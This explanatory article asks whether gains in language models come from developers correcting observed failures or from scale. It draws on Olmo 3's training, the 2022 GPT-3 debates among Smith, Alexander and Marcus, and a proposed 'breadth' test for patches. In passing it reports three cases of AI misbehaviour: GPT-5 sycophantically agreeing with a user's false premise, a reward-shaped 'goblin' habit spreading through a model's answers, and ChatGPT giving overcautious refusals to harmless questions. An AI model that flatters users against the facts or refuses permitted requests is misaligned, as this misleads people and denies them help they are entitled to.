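# Human correction of failures as a source of AI capability gains

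## How a language model is trained and where people step in

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one piece at a time. It learns which piece tends to come next from an enormous collection of writing. New models often get right what older ones got wrong. This may be because someone noticed the mistake and trained the model to avoid it, or because larger models stopped making it without anyone correcting it.

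Capability gains could come from correction or from scale. Correction is a change to data, reward, method or software that developers make because they have observed a failure. It depends on diagnosis, which means finding the failure and judging its cause well enough to decide what to change. Scale means more computation, a larger model or more data, added without any particular failure in mind. Both enter at several points in training, which are easiest to see by following one model from raw text onwards.

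Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a useful example because its makers published nearly everything, including the training text, the code and the intermediate versions as well as the finished models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). It was never among the strongest models, but its training stages follow a fairly standard order.

### Choosing the text

Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team began with 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, non-English pages, and pages that were too short or had too many symbols, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion.

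A small program then scored each page for quality. The team taught it to judge quality by giving it examples of good text (explanatory answers and chatbot conversations) and bad text (ordinary web pages). The team included the best-scoring pages in the training text up to seven times.

The team used a search to set the proportions of the different subjects. They trained many tiny models, each on a different blend of topics, fitted a formula that predicted test results from the blend, and chose the blend with the best predicted results. Computers ran the search, but people chose the tests, and that choice affected the blend. When the team used tests that emphasised mathematics or coding, the search returned blends that suited those subjects. The final blend was about 76% web pages, 14% academic documents and 7% program code, with much more science and software than the web contains.

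### Pretraining and the base model

In pretraining, the model learns to predict this text, which is split into tokens (words or fragments of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then slightly changes the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) to make that token more likely next time. Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Once people have chosen the text, the model's size and a handful of settings, the calculations run automatically, and nobody inspects the individual predictions.

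Compute is the amount of that arithmetic, counted in single operations (FLOP). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous Olmo generation, estimates it with a common rule of thumb, which multiplies the number of training tokens by the number of parameters and then by six. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6 × 5.5 trillion × 32 billion, or roughly 10²⁴ operations. The smaller one took about a quarter as many. Pretraining the larger model took about 45 days on 512 and later 1,024 specialised chips.

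Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 1 bit (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability). At one quarter the loss is 2 bits, and at certainty it is zero. The pretraining loss is the average over a lot of text. Ettinger and colleagues also divide the loss on a correct answer by the answer's length in bytes, so a loss of 1 bit on "Paris", which is five bytes long, becomes 0.2 bits per byte. They rely on this figure for small trial models, whose answers to exam questions are often no better than guesses, because the probability such a model gives to the right answer can rise long before the model starts to choose it.

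Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well produce another quiz question instead of an answer, because lists of quiz questions are common on the web. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes base models as generally not yet suited to specific practical uses.

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. GSM8K consists of school-level arithmetic word problems, and a model earns a point when its final number is right. After pretraining on the same blend of text, the smaller Olmo 3 model averaged 23.5 on a group of mathematics benchmarks and the larger one averaged 48.4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, they scored 62.3 and 71.7. The larger model's additional 25 billion parameters were not designed for arithmetic, so this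 is about as clear an example of gains from scale as published training runs offer.

Before post-training, the team tried to raise specific abilities by training both models on a further 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the amount already used. Ettinger and colleagues call this phase midtraining and count it as part of building the base model. For each ability, the researchers found or made new data, mixed 5 billion tokens of it with 5 billion tokens of web text, and trained briefly on the mixture. In the standard version of the trial, they compared the result with the same amount of training on web text alone. To improve reading comprehension, they had another language model write questions and answers about Wikipedia passages, under constraints modelled on the instructions given to human question-writers. That added nearly 2 points on a group of question-answering benchmarks. For mathematics,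 they took the 7,500 practice problems that accompany a benchmark called MATH and generated 100 similar problems from each.

Midtraining as a whole raised the smaller model's mathematics average from 23.5 to 59.8. The larger model had reached 48.4 before its own midtraining, with about four times the compute. Well-chosen data may not explain the whole gain, because training programs make smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end of a run, and that alone tends to raise scores. Some of the new problems also closely resembled the test, and stronger models had written some of the worked reasoning, so part of the computation behind the gain happened outside the smaller model's training. Size still mattered, as the larger model averaged 69.7 after midtraining.

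The team also had to decide which abilities to favour, and it settled on a compromise. A trial blend heavy in mathematics and code scored 60.8 in mathematics and 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside the sciences, while one heavy in general questions and answers scored 27.5 and 78.1.

### Post-training

Post-training covers all training after the base model. It usually starts with imitation, in which the model trains on prompts paired with good answers, again by predicting the next token. Olmo 3's reasoning version learned from about 2.3 million such examples. People gathered the prompts from real chatbot conversations and from collections of mathematics and coding problems, but other language models wrote the answers. The team used its judgement to filter the examples. It removed programs that failed their tests and reasoning that broke off before the end, and it cut back on requests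 for pictures, which a text model cannot make. It also chose between finished versions of the model partly by asking them informal questions and reading the replies.

The next stage is training on preferences. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) outlines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their comparisons, and further training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The Olmo 3 team used a simpler method that learns directly from the comparisons, without a reward model, and most of its comparisons involved no human judge. For the reasoning models, the team assumed that an answer from a model with 32 billion parameters was better than one from a model with 0.6 billion. This assumption was crude, but it worked. A development version of the smaller Olmo model started with an average score of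 70.3. The score fell to 64.5 when the model learned to imitate the better answers, and rose to 72.9 when it instead learned to prefer them to the worse ones.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts a task several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Olmo 3 used about 105,000 prompts. If a prompt asks for a reply without commas, for example, the program returns 1 if the reply has none and 0 otherwise. Open-ended conversation has no such check, so another language model scores each reply between 0 and 1. People decide what earns the reward and which tasks to include. The practice itself is automated and takes a lot of computing. For the larger Olmo 3 model, generating the attempts took about five times as much computing capacity as learning from them.

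After the first release, the team continued the larger model's run on the same prompts, from 750 steps to 2,300. This took another 21 days on 224 chips, about a ninth of the chip time used for pretraining. The score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and the score on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The score on a benchmark of general conversation fell by 5 points. Performance was still improving when the team stopped because it ran short of compute.

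### Testing, release and reports from users

Developers test a model throughout training. Ettinger and colleagues used 43 sets of tasks to guide development of the base model and held back four others until the end, to guard against tuning the model to the tests used to judge it. Testing took 10% to 20% of the compute budget while they were developing the smaller reasoning model.

A low score indicates a problem but not its cause. In one midtraining trial, the team included the special formatting markers that separate the turns of a chat, and the GSM8K score dropped from 49.43 to 0. The score fell mostly because the model had begun printing the markers in its answers, which disrupted the program that extracts the final number. More arithmetic practice would have been the wrong remedy. The team removed the markers and left them for a later stage.

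High scores can also mislead. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI* describes how outside researchers used Olmo 3's published data to show that paraphrased benchmark questions in the training text can inflate apparent progress. A model may then seem to have overcome a weakness when it was only trained on a paraphrase of the question.

After a model is released, users find failures that testing missed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such failure, from the first complaints to the fix. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. When the company examined the model's verbal habits, a researcher who had noticed goblins and gremlins in its answers suggested checking for those words too. The word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. The company did not find the cause until GPT-5.4, when staff discovered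 that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". A reward meant to encourage that personality had given higher scores to answers with creature words, and the habit had spread to answers written without the personality switched on.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training and learned the habit anyway, so OpenAI added a written instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress it. The instruction is also a correction, although it doesn't change the model's parameters.

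### Why the stage of training does not settle the question

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as extremely compute-intensive, and post-training as moderately compute-intensive but very labour-intensive. It also reports that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training, and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Both stages of training include changes aimed at correcting a failure and changes that only add scale, so this shift does not show that people's corrections have been taking over from scale.

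| | Scale: no particular failure in view | Correction: a response to an observed failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining** | Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters on the same blend of text raised the mathematics average from 23.5 to 48.4 (Ettinger and colleagues) | Question-and-answer text made to improve reading comprehension added nearly 2 points on question-answering benchmarks (Ettinger and colleagues) |
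| **Post-training** | Running reinforcement learning for 2,300 steps instead of 750, on the same prompts, raised the IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1 (Ettinger and colleagues) | Removing a reward that favoured creature words, and filtering the training data, to stop the goblins (OpenAI) |

The cells are not fully separate. The longer reinforcement learning run counts as scale because the team changed only its length. But close to a third of the prompts were exercises in following precise instructions, which people had selected earlier. The largest gain came on a test of that skill, so the added compute amplified the effect of that earlier choice.

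Some improvements fit neither column of the table. The Olmo team rewrote its reinforcement learning software and repeated a 15-day run in 6 days with similar results, without adding compute or responding to a mistake in the model's output. Much of the general cleaning of web text also lets the same compute achieve more, regardless of which mistakes the model makes. A newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI suggests that better data, much of it synthetic and targeted at particular tasks, may account for most of the recent savings in training compute. Such data can belong in either column or in neither, depending on why people made it.

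## The argument that engineers, not scale, remove the errors

Developers rarely publish their reasons for changing a model's training, so outsiders usually see only that a new version correctly answers a question the old one got wrong. In 2022 several critics and bloggers argued publicly about what to infer from such changes. Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, thought he had seen people correcting OpenAI's GPT-3 from one day to the next. The blogger Scott Alexander expected larger models to stop making such errors even without those corrections. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that models could stop making particular errors without gaining any understanding.

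### Smith's questions and the 40 contractors

In early January 2022 Smith reported that GPT-3 gave contradictory answers when he asked whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. Two of the four answers were yes, one was no, and one was a question about whether he had a TV. In *The AI Illusion* (2022), an article for the website Mind Matters, he writes that he tried again on 18 March and got a sensible warning both times. The model had also stopped inventing reasons for a correlation between Donald Trump's tweets and the temperature in Pyongyang. Smith had just read in OpenAI's documentation that about 40 contractors labelled its training data, and he concluded that they had most likely written good answers to his questions by hand.

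Smith then looked for new questions that the model handled badly, and told one of his sons that the labellers would probably fix the answers soon. On 18 March he asked GPT-3 whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, and it answered that it depended on the situation. On 19 March it recommended the match. Four other evasive answers had become direct overnight. But when he asked whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire, the answer was evasive again. He took this to confirm that people had fixed only the answers to the questions he had typed.

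Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, spread the story on his blog under a headline about an army of humans fixing GPT-3's bad answers. Some of his readers thought chance had misled Smith. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. One reader repeated the campfire question and got "A match" on one try and a recommendation of either tool on another. Smith replied that he had repeated his questions too, and that the answers stayed the same within each day but changed between the first day and the second, a pattern that chance alone does not easily produce.

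Katyanna Quach, a reporter for The Register, asked OpenAI about the claim, and a spokesperson told her that the company "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith then wrote on Gelman's blog that he had been mistaken. Gelman changed his headline and added a note, but Smith's original article still contains the claim.

A change of model version explains the pattern better. OpenAI offered several versions of GPT-3 side by side. When a reader put Smith's questions to two of them, text-davinci-001 gave answers like those of 18 March, and text-davinci-002 gave answers like those of 19 March. Anyone could repeat the comparison with the randomness turned off. The release dates also fit. On 27 January, after Smith's first round of questions, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that models trained with human feedback had become the default.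 *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3* (2022), a forum post, dates OpenAI's announcement of text-davinci-002 as the latest version to 15 March.

| Date in 2022 | Smith's result | Version that most likely answered |
|---|---|---|
| By 3 January | Contradictory or absurd answers | The original GPT-3, without training on human feedback |
| 18 March | Sensible answers to the old questions, evasive answers to several new ones | text-davinci-001 |
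| 19 March | Sensible answers to those new questions, evasive answers to some others | text-davinci-002 |

The last column is based on matching the answers, not on records from OpenAI. But a later result of Smith's also counts against hand-editing. On 19 March he got a firm answer from the model against grading students with random numbers. On 28 March he got the answer that no one answer fitted all situations and that he should use his judgement. A correction written by hand would be unlikely to disappear within nine days.

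People had still shaped the answers. OpenAI trained the models it made the default in January by having contractors write example answers and rank the model's own, using prompts that customers had submitted to an earlier version. The next version, text-davinci-002, also learned from example answers, and its training data ended in June 2021, according to *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), a copy of the company's model list. That was about six months before Smith published his first examples of failures, so the training that improved the answers to his questions was general practice in answering questions and probably included none of the ones he asked. This training was still a correction, because OpenAI introduced it after seeing that GPT-3 often failed to do what users wanted. OpenAI also placed text-davinci-002 in a later family of models, GPT-3.5, so changes to the base model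 may explain part of the improvement between the two days.

### Alexander's bet on size

Three months later Alexander defended the opposite explanation in *My Bet* (2022). A reader called Vitor had told him that image generators muddled the objects in a scene because they had no model of the world. Alexander bet him $100 that a generator available in June 2025 would correctly draw at least three of five odd scenes, given ten tries at each. One scene was an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick.

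To explain his confidence, Alexander retested failures that Marcus had published. In January 2020 Marcus had listed prompts that GPT-2 completed absurdly. In one, GPT-2 added another trophy to two on a table and got five. Alexander gave nine of these prompts to the newest GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He then tried six prompts that the first GPT-3 had failed, from *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), a magazine article by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. For a prompt about getting a wide table through a doorway, the old model's solution had been to saw the door in half, while the new model's was to take the legs off the table. Alexander gave the new model 4.5 out of 6 on this set.

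He also considered whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples to the training data by hand. He reported trying a similar example alongside each GPT-2 prompt and finding no sign of this, but he did not print these variants.

This did not show that size was the cause. Alexander called the new model bigger, but he was probably using text-davinci-002, which OpenAI's list described by its training on example answers, not its size. Davis and Marcus (2022) used that version in the same month for *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*. When they gave it a prompt about a lawyer with only a bathing suit to wear to court, the first 15 words of its answer were almost identical to those Alexander had received. His comparison therefore mixed the effects of any change in pretraining with those of training on answers that people had written or approved.

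Marcus replied within a day in *What does it mean when an AI fails* (2022). He accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to answer any given example correctly. He credited most of the improvement to larger collections of text, which help a machine that matches patterns, but denied that they had brought any comprehension. He also mentioned that OpenAI might have added the failed examples to its training set, but only as a possibility that outsiders could not rule out while the company kept its data secret.

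In 2022 Marcus credited more text, which is a form of scale, with removing many of the errors. He did not argue that engineers had removed them. He and Alexander disagreed about whether the improvement would ever amount to understanding. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

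The bet with Vitor took the full three years to settle. In June 2022 the best generator drew none of the five scenes correctly. Alexander claimed victory that September, but graders from Surge, a company that collects human judgements for AI developers, accepted only one scene then and two in January 2024. On 1 June 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five correctly on the first attempt, as Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025).

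### The argument in three premises

The claim that engineers remove the errors combines three premises:

1. Failures that critics publish disappear from later versions.
2. They disappear because people saw them and trained the model against them.
3. Such training fixes the reported cases and not the ability behind them.

If all of this is right, the gain comes from the engineers' corrections, not from scale, and new failures will be as easy to find as the old ones were.

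Smith came closest to stating the whole argument in *The LLM Deep Fake* (2023), also for Mind Matters. His example was a puzzle about three cards: one red on both sides, one blue on both sides, and one red on one side and green on the other. Someone draws a card and sees a red side. The chance that the other side is green is 1/3, because only one of the three red sides has green behind it. ChatGPT got this wrong. Smith predicted that it would at some point "be tweaked" to answer correctly, and that anyone could then expose the same weakness by changing the colours or the number of cards.

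### Whether published failures disappear

Alexander had tested only prompts that an older model had failed, so his method could reveal improvement but not decline. Davis and Marcus therefore reran all 80 of their 2020 examples on text-davinci-002. The answers were less bizarre and stayed closer to the subject. Under strict marking, however, the success rate rose only from 45% to 50%, and some earlier successes became failures. In one prompt, there are six frogs on a log, two leave, and three more join. The 2020 model correctly answered seven, but the 2022 model answered five.

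Not every failure went away quickly. Smith first asked ChatGPT the card puzzle in April 2023. When he tried it again two months later, to see whether its "human handlers" had trained it, he got three different wrong answers.

The premise holds up better over longer periods. Soon after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a contributor to an online forum gave it all 15 prompts from Alexander's post, and it answered every one correctly. The tester had first asked for short completions, which may have helped, and had tried none of the prompts that older models got right. To measure the change, a tester would have to include those prompts and run every prompt several times on each version, since some failures disappear by chance on a second try.

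GPT-4's perfect score is strong evidence that most of these particular failures went away. But GPT-4 differed from the first GPT-3 in both its pretraining and its training on human feedback, so the score doesn't show which difference was responsible.

### Whether people trained them away

Writers who argue that people trained the errors away often infer this only from the improved answers. An October article from Mind Matters (2025) recalls that a model once told Smith that Russia had launched bears into space and gave him the bears' names. Good models now answer that there were none, and the article concludes that somebody patched the error. That may be true, but a model that had learned more about space flight would also give the right answer, even if nobody had seen Smith's question.

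The original GPT-3 is a better test, because OpenAI trained it only to predict text, before it applied human feedback to its products. The forum post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reported that GPT-3 handled all the examples the tester had tried so far from Marcus's GPT-2 article. GPT-3 had roughly 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and no contractors had been ranking its answers. However, the tester had presented the questions as a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, whom the prompt described as answering clearly and correctly, and some of the improvement may have come from that framing.

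The dates are less helpful for text-davinci-002. Its training data ended before Smith published his questions but well after Marcus and Davis published theirs in 2020, so it could have included Marcus and Davis's examples. Training on the critics' articles alone might not have helped the model much, because they reprinted GPT-3's wrong answers, and a model trained to predict that text learns to continue the prompt with the mistake. Somebody would probably have had to supply better answers, and OpenAI's contractors did write answers to customers' prompts.

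Marcus has since given this possibility more weight. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), he argues that any prompt that has circulated in public may end up in the training data, and that developers can add variations of it with the help of "large armies of subcontractors". The prompts for Alexander's image bet had been public for three years, so developers could easily have come across them. But Marcus has no record of anyone training on them, and his argument shows only that success on a famous prompt is weak evidence of a general ability.

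Developers could settle the question for a given error by publishing what they changed and why, as OpenAI did with the goblins. Critics could also gather evidence themselves by keeping half of the failures they find private. If the private failures disappeared from later versions as fast as the published ones, publication could not be the main reason for the improvement. They would have to test models whose developers do not keep users' questions, or the failures would not be private.

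### Whether the training reaches beyond the reported cases

A patch is a correction that helps only with the reported failure and close copies of it. Smith thought he had found one when the model, asked about fire, chose a match over a bat but hedged between a match and a box. Nobody had edited the first answer, though, so the contrast shows only that the model handled one question well and a similar one badly, which models also do without any patching.

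Marcus's evidence from 2025 is stronger. Within minutes of reading about Alexander's win, he found scenes that GPT-4o could not draw. One had five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and the model failed four times in a row. Marcus argues that succeeding on prompts people have discussed but failing on new ones suggests a fragile mechanism. But his scene was also harder than those in the bet, so the model may have failed because of the difficulty rather than the unfamiliarity. Alexander had found the same limit when GPT-4o could not quite manage a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven with a key in its mouth.

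There is also some evidence of wider improvement. A forum user reworded a couple of the old text prompts for GPT-4 and reported that it did just as well. Marcus himself found GPT-4o "markedly better" than DALL-E 2, the image generator of 2022, in his informal tests. These checks are small, but patches for famous prompts would not have produced their results. The effects of narrow training can also spread further than anyone intended, as happened with the goblins.

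Marcus replies that outputs alone cannot reveal understanding, because many different mechanisms can produce the same answer. Different mechanisms can also produce the same wrong answer. In 2022 Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Few people would conclude that the child lacked a faculty that adults have. A more useful test would take a correction that a developer has documented and compare the gain on the reported cases with the gain on new cases of equal difficulty.

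Patches alone might make a model harder to catch out, if there were enough of them. Critics have continued to find failures. In September 2025, Smith asked GPT-5 why the label for a foot in a picture was pointing at a shoulder (Mind Matters, 2025). The label was not pointing at a shoulder, but the model congratulated him on spotting the mistake and offered to fix it. Such examples show that failures exist but don't show how common they are. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), Davis is unusually open about this, describing his results as somewhat cherry-picked and mentioning about ten correct answers to one story that he left out.

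The prompts that critics use to show failures have also become more elaborate. In 2020, GPT-2 failed when asked to add one trophy to two. By 2025, Marcus was asking for five characters with unusual bodies or burdens in a fixed order. He had written in 2022 that breaking GPT-4 might take three paragraphs where one had been enough before. Testers could measure whether new failures are as easy to find by counting attempts, if they recorded every question they asked and kept the difficulty constant.

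### Where Marcus and Alexander stand

By 2025 Marcus had moved closer to the view that engineers remove the errors. He wrote that developers can build extra training data for "any specific known problem" without reaching a general solution, and that the field is full of Band-Aids that work for one problem and not the next. He still gave scale some of the credit. In *How to Rethink A.I.* (2025), a New York Times essay, he wrote that scaling had worked for a while before it began to falter. His example was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, which had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was, in his view, only moderately better. He was judging the models of mid-2025, which developers have since replaced.

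Alexander still holds that understanding is a matter of degree. He thinks models move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and people call it real understanding when the patterns are as deep as those humans can match. He has become less definite about what produces the deeper patterns. In 2022 he credited size, but in 2025 he wrote that the skills needed for very complicated pictures, such as planning, might "be added in by hand", emerge from scaling and training, or come from both.

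Both men have made forecasts still open at the end of 2026. Marcus predicts that, because of limits inherent in language models, it will still be easy at the end of 2027 to find pictures that these systems get wrong in ways a teenager would notice. In 2022 Alexander gave a 66% chance that before 2030 someone would release a language model that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He suggested such a model might beat a ten-year-old on questions like Marcus's.

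## What counts as a patch and how to test for one

Testers can tell whether a particular fix is a Band-Aid, as Marcus suspects, or something deeper only if they first agree on what a patch is and how to measure one.

### Definitions

A failure is an answer that falls short of a standard people could have stated beforehand, such as the correct sum or the format the user asked for. A model's answers to the same question can vary, so it usually has a failure rate on that question. If it gets a sum right four times out of five, its failure rate on that sum is 20%, and someone who asks once may get a right or a wrong answer.

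Corrections are changes that developers make in response to an observed failure, so what counts as one depends on their reasons. They rest on a diagnosis, which can be wrong. Whether a correction is a patch, helping only with the reported failure and close copies of it, depends on its results alone. Breadth expresses those results as a number:

breadth = gain on unseen variants ÷ gain on the reported cases

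A variant is a new question that needs the same skill and is about as hard. It is unseen if it was not in the training data. A breadth near 0 indicates a patch, while a breadth near 1 means that performance improved as much on new questions as on the reported ones. No natural cut-off separates the two, and the measured breadth depends on which variants the testers choose.

### Hard cases

Soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, users published sexist and racist answers it had given, and OpenAI quickly had it answer such prompts with a largely canned refusal. In *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things*, Marcus and Davis describe this fix as both too loose and too strict. People got around it by asking indirectly, while some harmless requests drew absurdly cautious replies. A question about the gender of the first US president sometimes got a correct answer and sometimes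 a refusal. A filter like this is a patch that also makes answers to other requests worse. Breadth doesn't capture that damage, because breadth covers only the failure and its variants.

Training examples are harder to classify. Models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry", partly because they receive text as tokens rather than letters. If developers add examples with the right answer, the model may learn to count letters, or it may learn only that the answer is three. A tester can find out which by asking about "blueberry", which has two r's, but not by asking about "raspberry" or "cranberry", which also have three. Developers could instead respond to the same complaint by training on thousands of words with the letters spelled out, and that correction might apply much more broadly.

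Giving the model a calculator is a correction if developers do it because the model gets sums wrong. It is hardly a patch, because the calculator also handles sums that nobody has reported. The model still has to recognise when it needs the calculator and what to enter, so the variants should include word problems. Without the calculator, the model may be as bad at arithmetic as before, so testers have to say whether they are measuring the model alone or the model with its tools. In a 2023 study listed in Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments*, Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tested GPT-4 with two plug-ins, one for calculation and one for running programs.

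A new data mix can raise results across a whole subject, as midtraining did for Olmo 3 in mathematics. If the developers chose the mix because mathematics scores were low, it is a correction, and probably a broad one. The reported failure is a low average on a benchmark rather than a particular wrong answer. Testers would measure the correction's breadth by comparing the gain on that benchmark with the gain on new questions in the same subject.

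### Skills that developers supply

A model may answer new questions well because its developers expected questions of that kind. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) therefore distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. System-centric generalisation means handling situations that are new to the system, and developer-aware generalisation means handling situations that are new to its developers as well.

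Smith's puzzle about the three coloured cards shows the difference. Suppose a developer reads about it, writes a thousand versions with other colours and numbers of cards, and trains a model on them. If the model then solves a version outside that set, it has generalised in the system-centric sense but not in the developer-aware sense, because the developer foresaw that people would change the colours. To generalise in the developer-aware sense, the model would have to solve a kind of probability puzzle that nobody at the company had thought of.

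Chollet doesn't count skill supplied by developers as evidence of a system's intelligence. He argues that unlimited data or built-in knowledge lets developers give a system any level of skill at a task and so hide how poorly it generalises. One of his examples is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved the geometric puzzles found in intelligence tests. Its programmer had worked out how to solve such puzzles and written the method into the program. Chollet considers the developers of such a program, rather than the program itself, to be solving the test.

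One can also argue that the skill is the model's own. Chollet quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck, who complained that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as playing good checkers, critics replied "that's not thinking". People also learn most of their skills from others, and we still count a child's arithmetic as the child's own. Chollet answers that a person who plays chess well must have a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess, whereas a chess program may have no such ability. But he accepts that skill at a task is the right measure when people want the system only for that task.

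The better answer depends on what someone wants to know. For a user who needs letters counted, a trained skill is a real gain in capability, whoever thought of training it. But skill on anticipated problems is weak evidence of how a model will handle a problem that nobody anticipated. Chollet's distinction is also harder to apply to language models than to ANALOGY. No developer has read the trillions of tokens a model trains on, so a situation can be new to every developer and still appear in the training data.

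### Why re-asking old failures misleads

The simplest way to check for improvement is to test a model's next version on the current one's failures, but this can show progress where there is none.

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions. The model answers 50 easier questions correctly 80% of the time and 50 harder ones correctly 20% of the time. On average, it fails 10 of the easier questions and 40 of the harder ones. The tester then re-asks only those 50 failed questions, without changing the model. On average, the model now gets 8 of the easier questions and 8 of the harder ones right, so 16 of the 50 failures seem fixed.

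The model has lost just as many of its earlier successes, but the tester did not re-ask those.

| | Right on the first try | Wrong on the first try |
|---|---|---|
| **50 easier questions (80%)** | 40, of which 8 are wrong on the second | 10, of which 8 are right on the second |
| **50 harder questions (20%)** | 10, of which 8 are wrong on the second | 40, of which 8 are right on the second |
| **All 100** | 50, of which 16 are lost | 50, of which 16 are gained |

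This supports Davis's complaint about Alexander's re-test in 2022, which used only prompts that an older model had failed. Davis and Marcus point out that developers release a new version when it is better on average by the measures they care about, with no guarantee that it will keep every earlier success. Re-testing only the failures can even make a worse model look better. If the two success rates in the example fell from 80% to 70% and from 20% to 15%, total successes would drop from 50 to about 42, but a tester who re-asked only the old failures would still count 13 as fixed.

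Small samples add to the problem. BLOG@CACM's *How Not to Test GPT-3*, also by Marcus and Davis, objects that Alexander's six prompts from their article were too few to measure a change. In the example, each old failure has on average a 32% chance of being answered correctly on a second try. Someone who re-asked six of them would get at least four correct answers about 9% of the time, even if the model had not changed.

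The same caution applies to the puzzle about frogs on a log, which GPT-3 got right in 2020 and wrong in 2022. One answer from each year isn't enough to tell a real decline from chance, and Davis and Marcus acknowledged that the answers would vary between runs. They also ran almost every prompt at two settings in 2020 but at only one in 2022, so the two years' success rates are not quite comparable.

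### A sound test

To avoid these problems, testers would ask both the old and new versions every question several times, including the reported failures. A reported failure is in the collection because the old version got it wrong at least once, but that version's true success rate on the question may have been well above zero.

They would also write new variants, preferably after the developers had finished training the new version. Famous questions are unsuitable because they may be in the training data. GPT-3 passed well-known psychology tests of whether someone can tell that another person has a false belief about where a toy is. According to the BLOG@CACM post, the papers behind those tests have more than 11,000 citations, and ChatGPT failed a version about a bookmark. The post asked AI companies to let people mark test questions to keep them out of the training data.

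A good variant can change the answer, as "blueberry" does, or add an irrelevant detail. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis whatever their size. All the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this.

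The controls are questions that the old version answered reliably. If the new version gets them wrong, the correction or some other change has done damage, as the canned refusals did.

Finally, the model versions have to stay frozen during the test, or the testers may measure a different model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) excludes Gemini 3.5 Flash from its results because Google had retired the model and was sending its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Settings also matter, especially how much a model may reason before it answers.

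In a hypothetical example, users report 20 words whose letters a model miscounts, and the developers then train it on letter counting. Testers write questions about 20 new words and choose 20 other questions that the old version answered reliably. They ask the old and new versions these 40 questions and the 20 about the reported words, repeating each question ten times.

| | Old version | New version | Change in percentage points |
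|---|---|---|---|
| **Reported failures** | 25% | 95% | +70 |
| **Fresh variants** | 30% | 65% | +35 |
| **Controls** | 96% | 95% | −1 |

The breadth is 35 ÷ 70, or 0.5, so the new words gained half as much as the reported ones, with little loss elsewhere. If the score on the new words had risen only from 30% to 32%, the breadth would be 0.03 and the correction would be a patch.

If the testers had assumed that the old version always failed the reported cases, instead of asking it those questions again, they would have put the gain on those cases at 95 points, and the breadth would have fallen to 0.37. The same assumption causes a worse error with the unchanged model from the previous example. Its success rate on its old failures would seem to rise from 0% to 32%, while its rate on a fresh set with the same mix of difficulty would stay at 50%. The breadth would be zero, and the testers would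 report a patch although nobody had corrected anything.

A high breadth doesn't show that the correction caused the gain, because two released versions usually differ in many ways. A larger model, for example, might have improved on both sets of words without practice at counting letters. Outsiders usually can't check the cause, but developers can by training one version with the new examples and another without them, as the Olmo team did when it tried out new data.

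### Contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated if its test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. The score may then reflect memory more than skill. Fresh questions can reveal this too, provided they are as hard as the old ones.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model. They took particular care to make the two sets equally difficult, matching the number of steps in a solution and the size of the answers. When 19 people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

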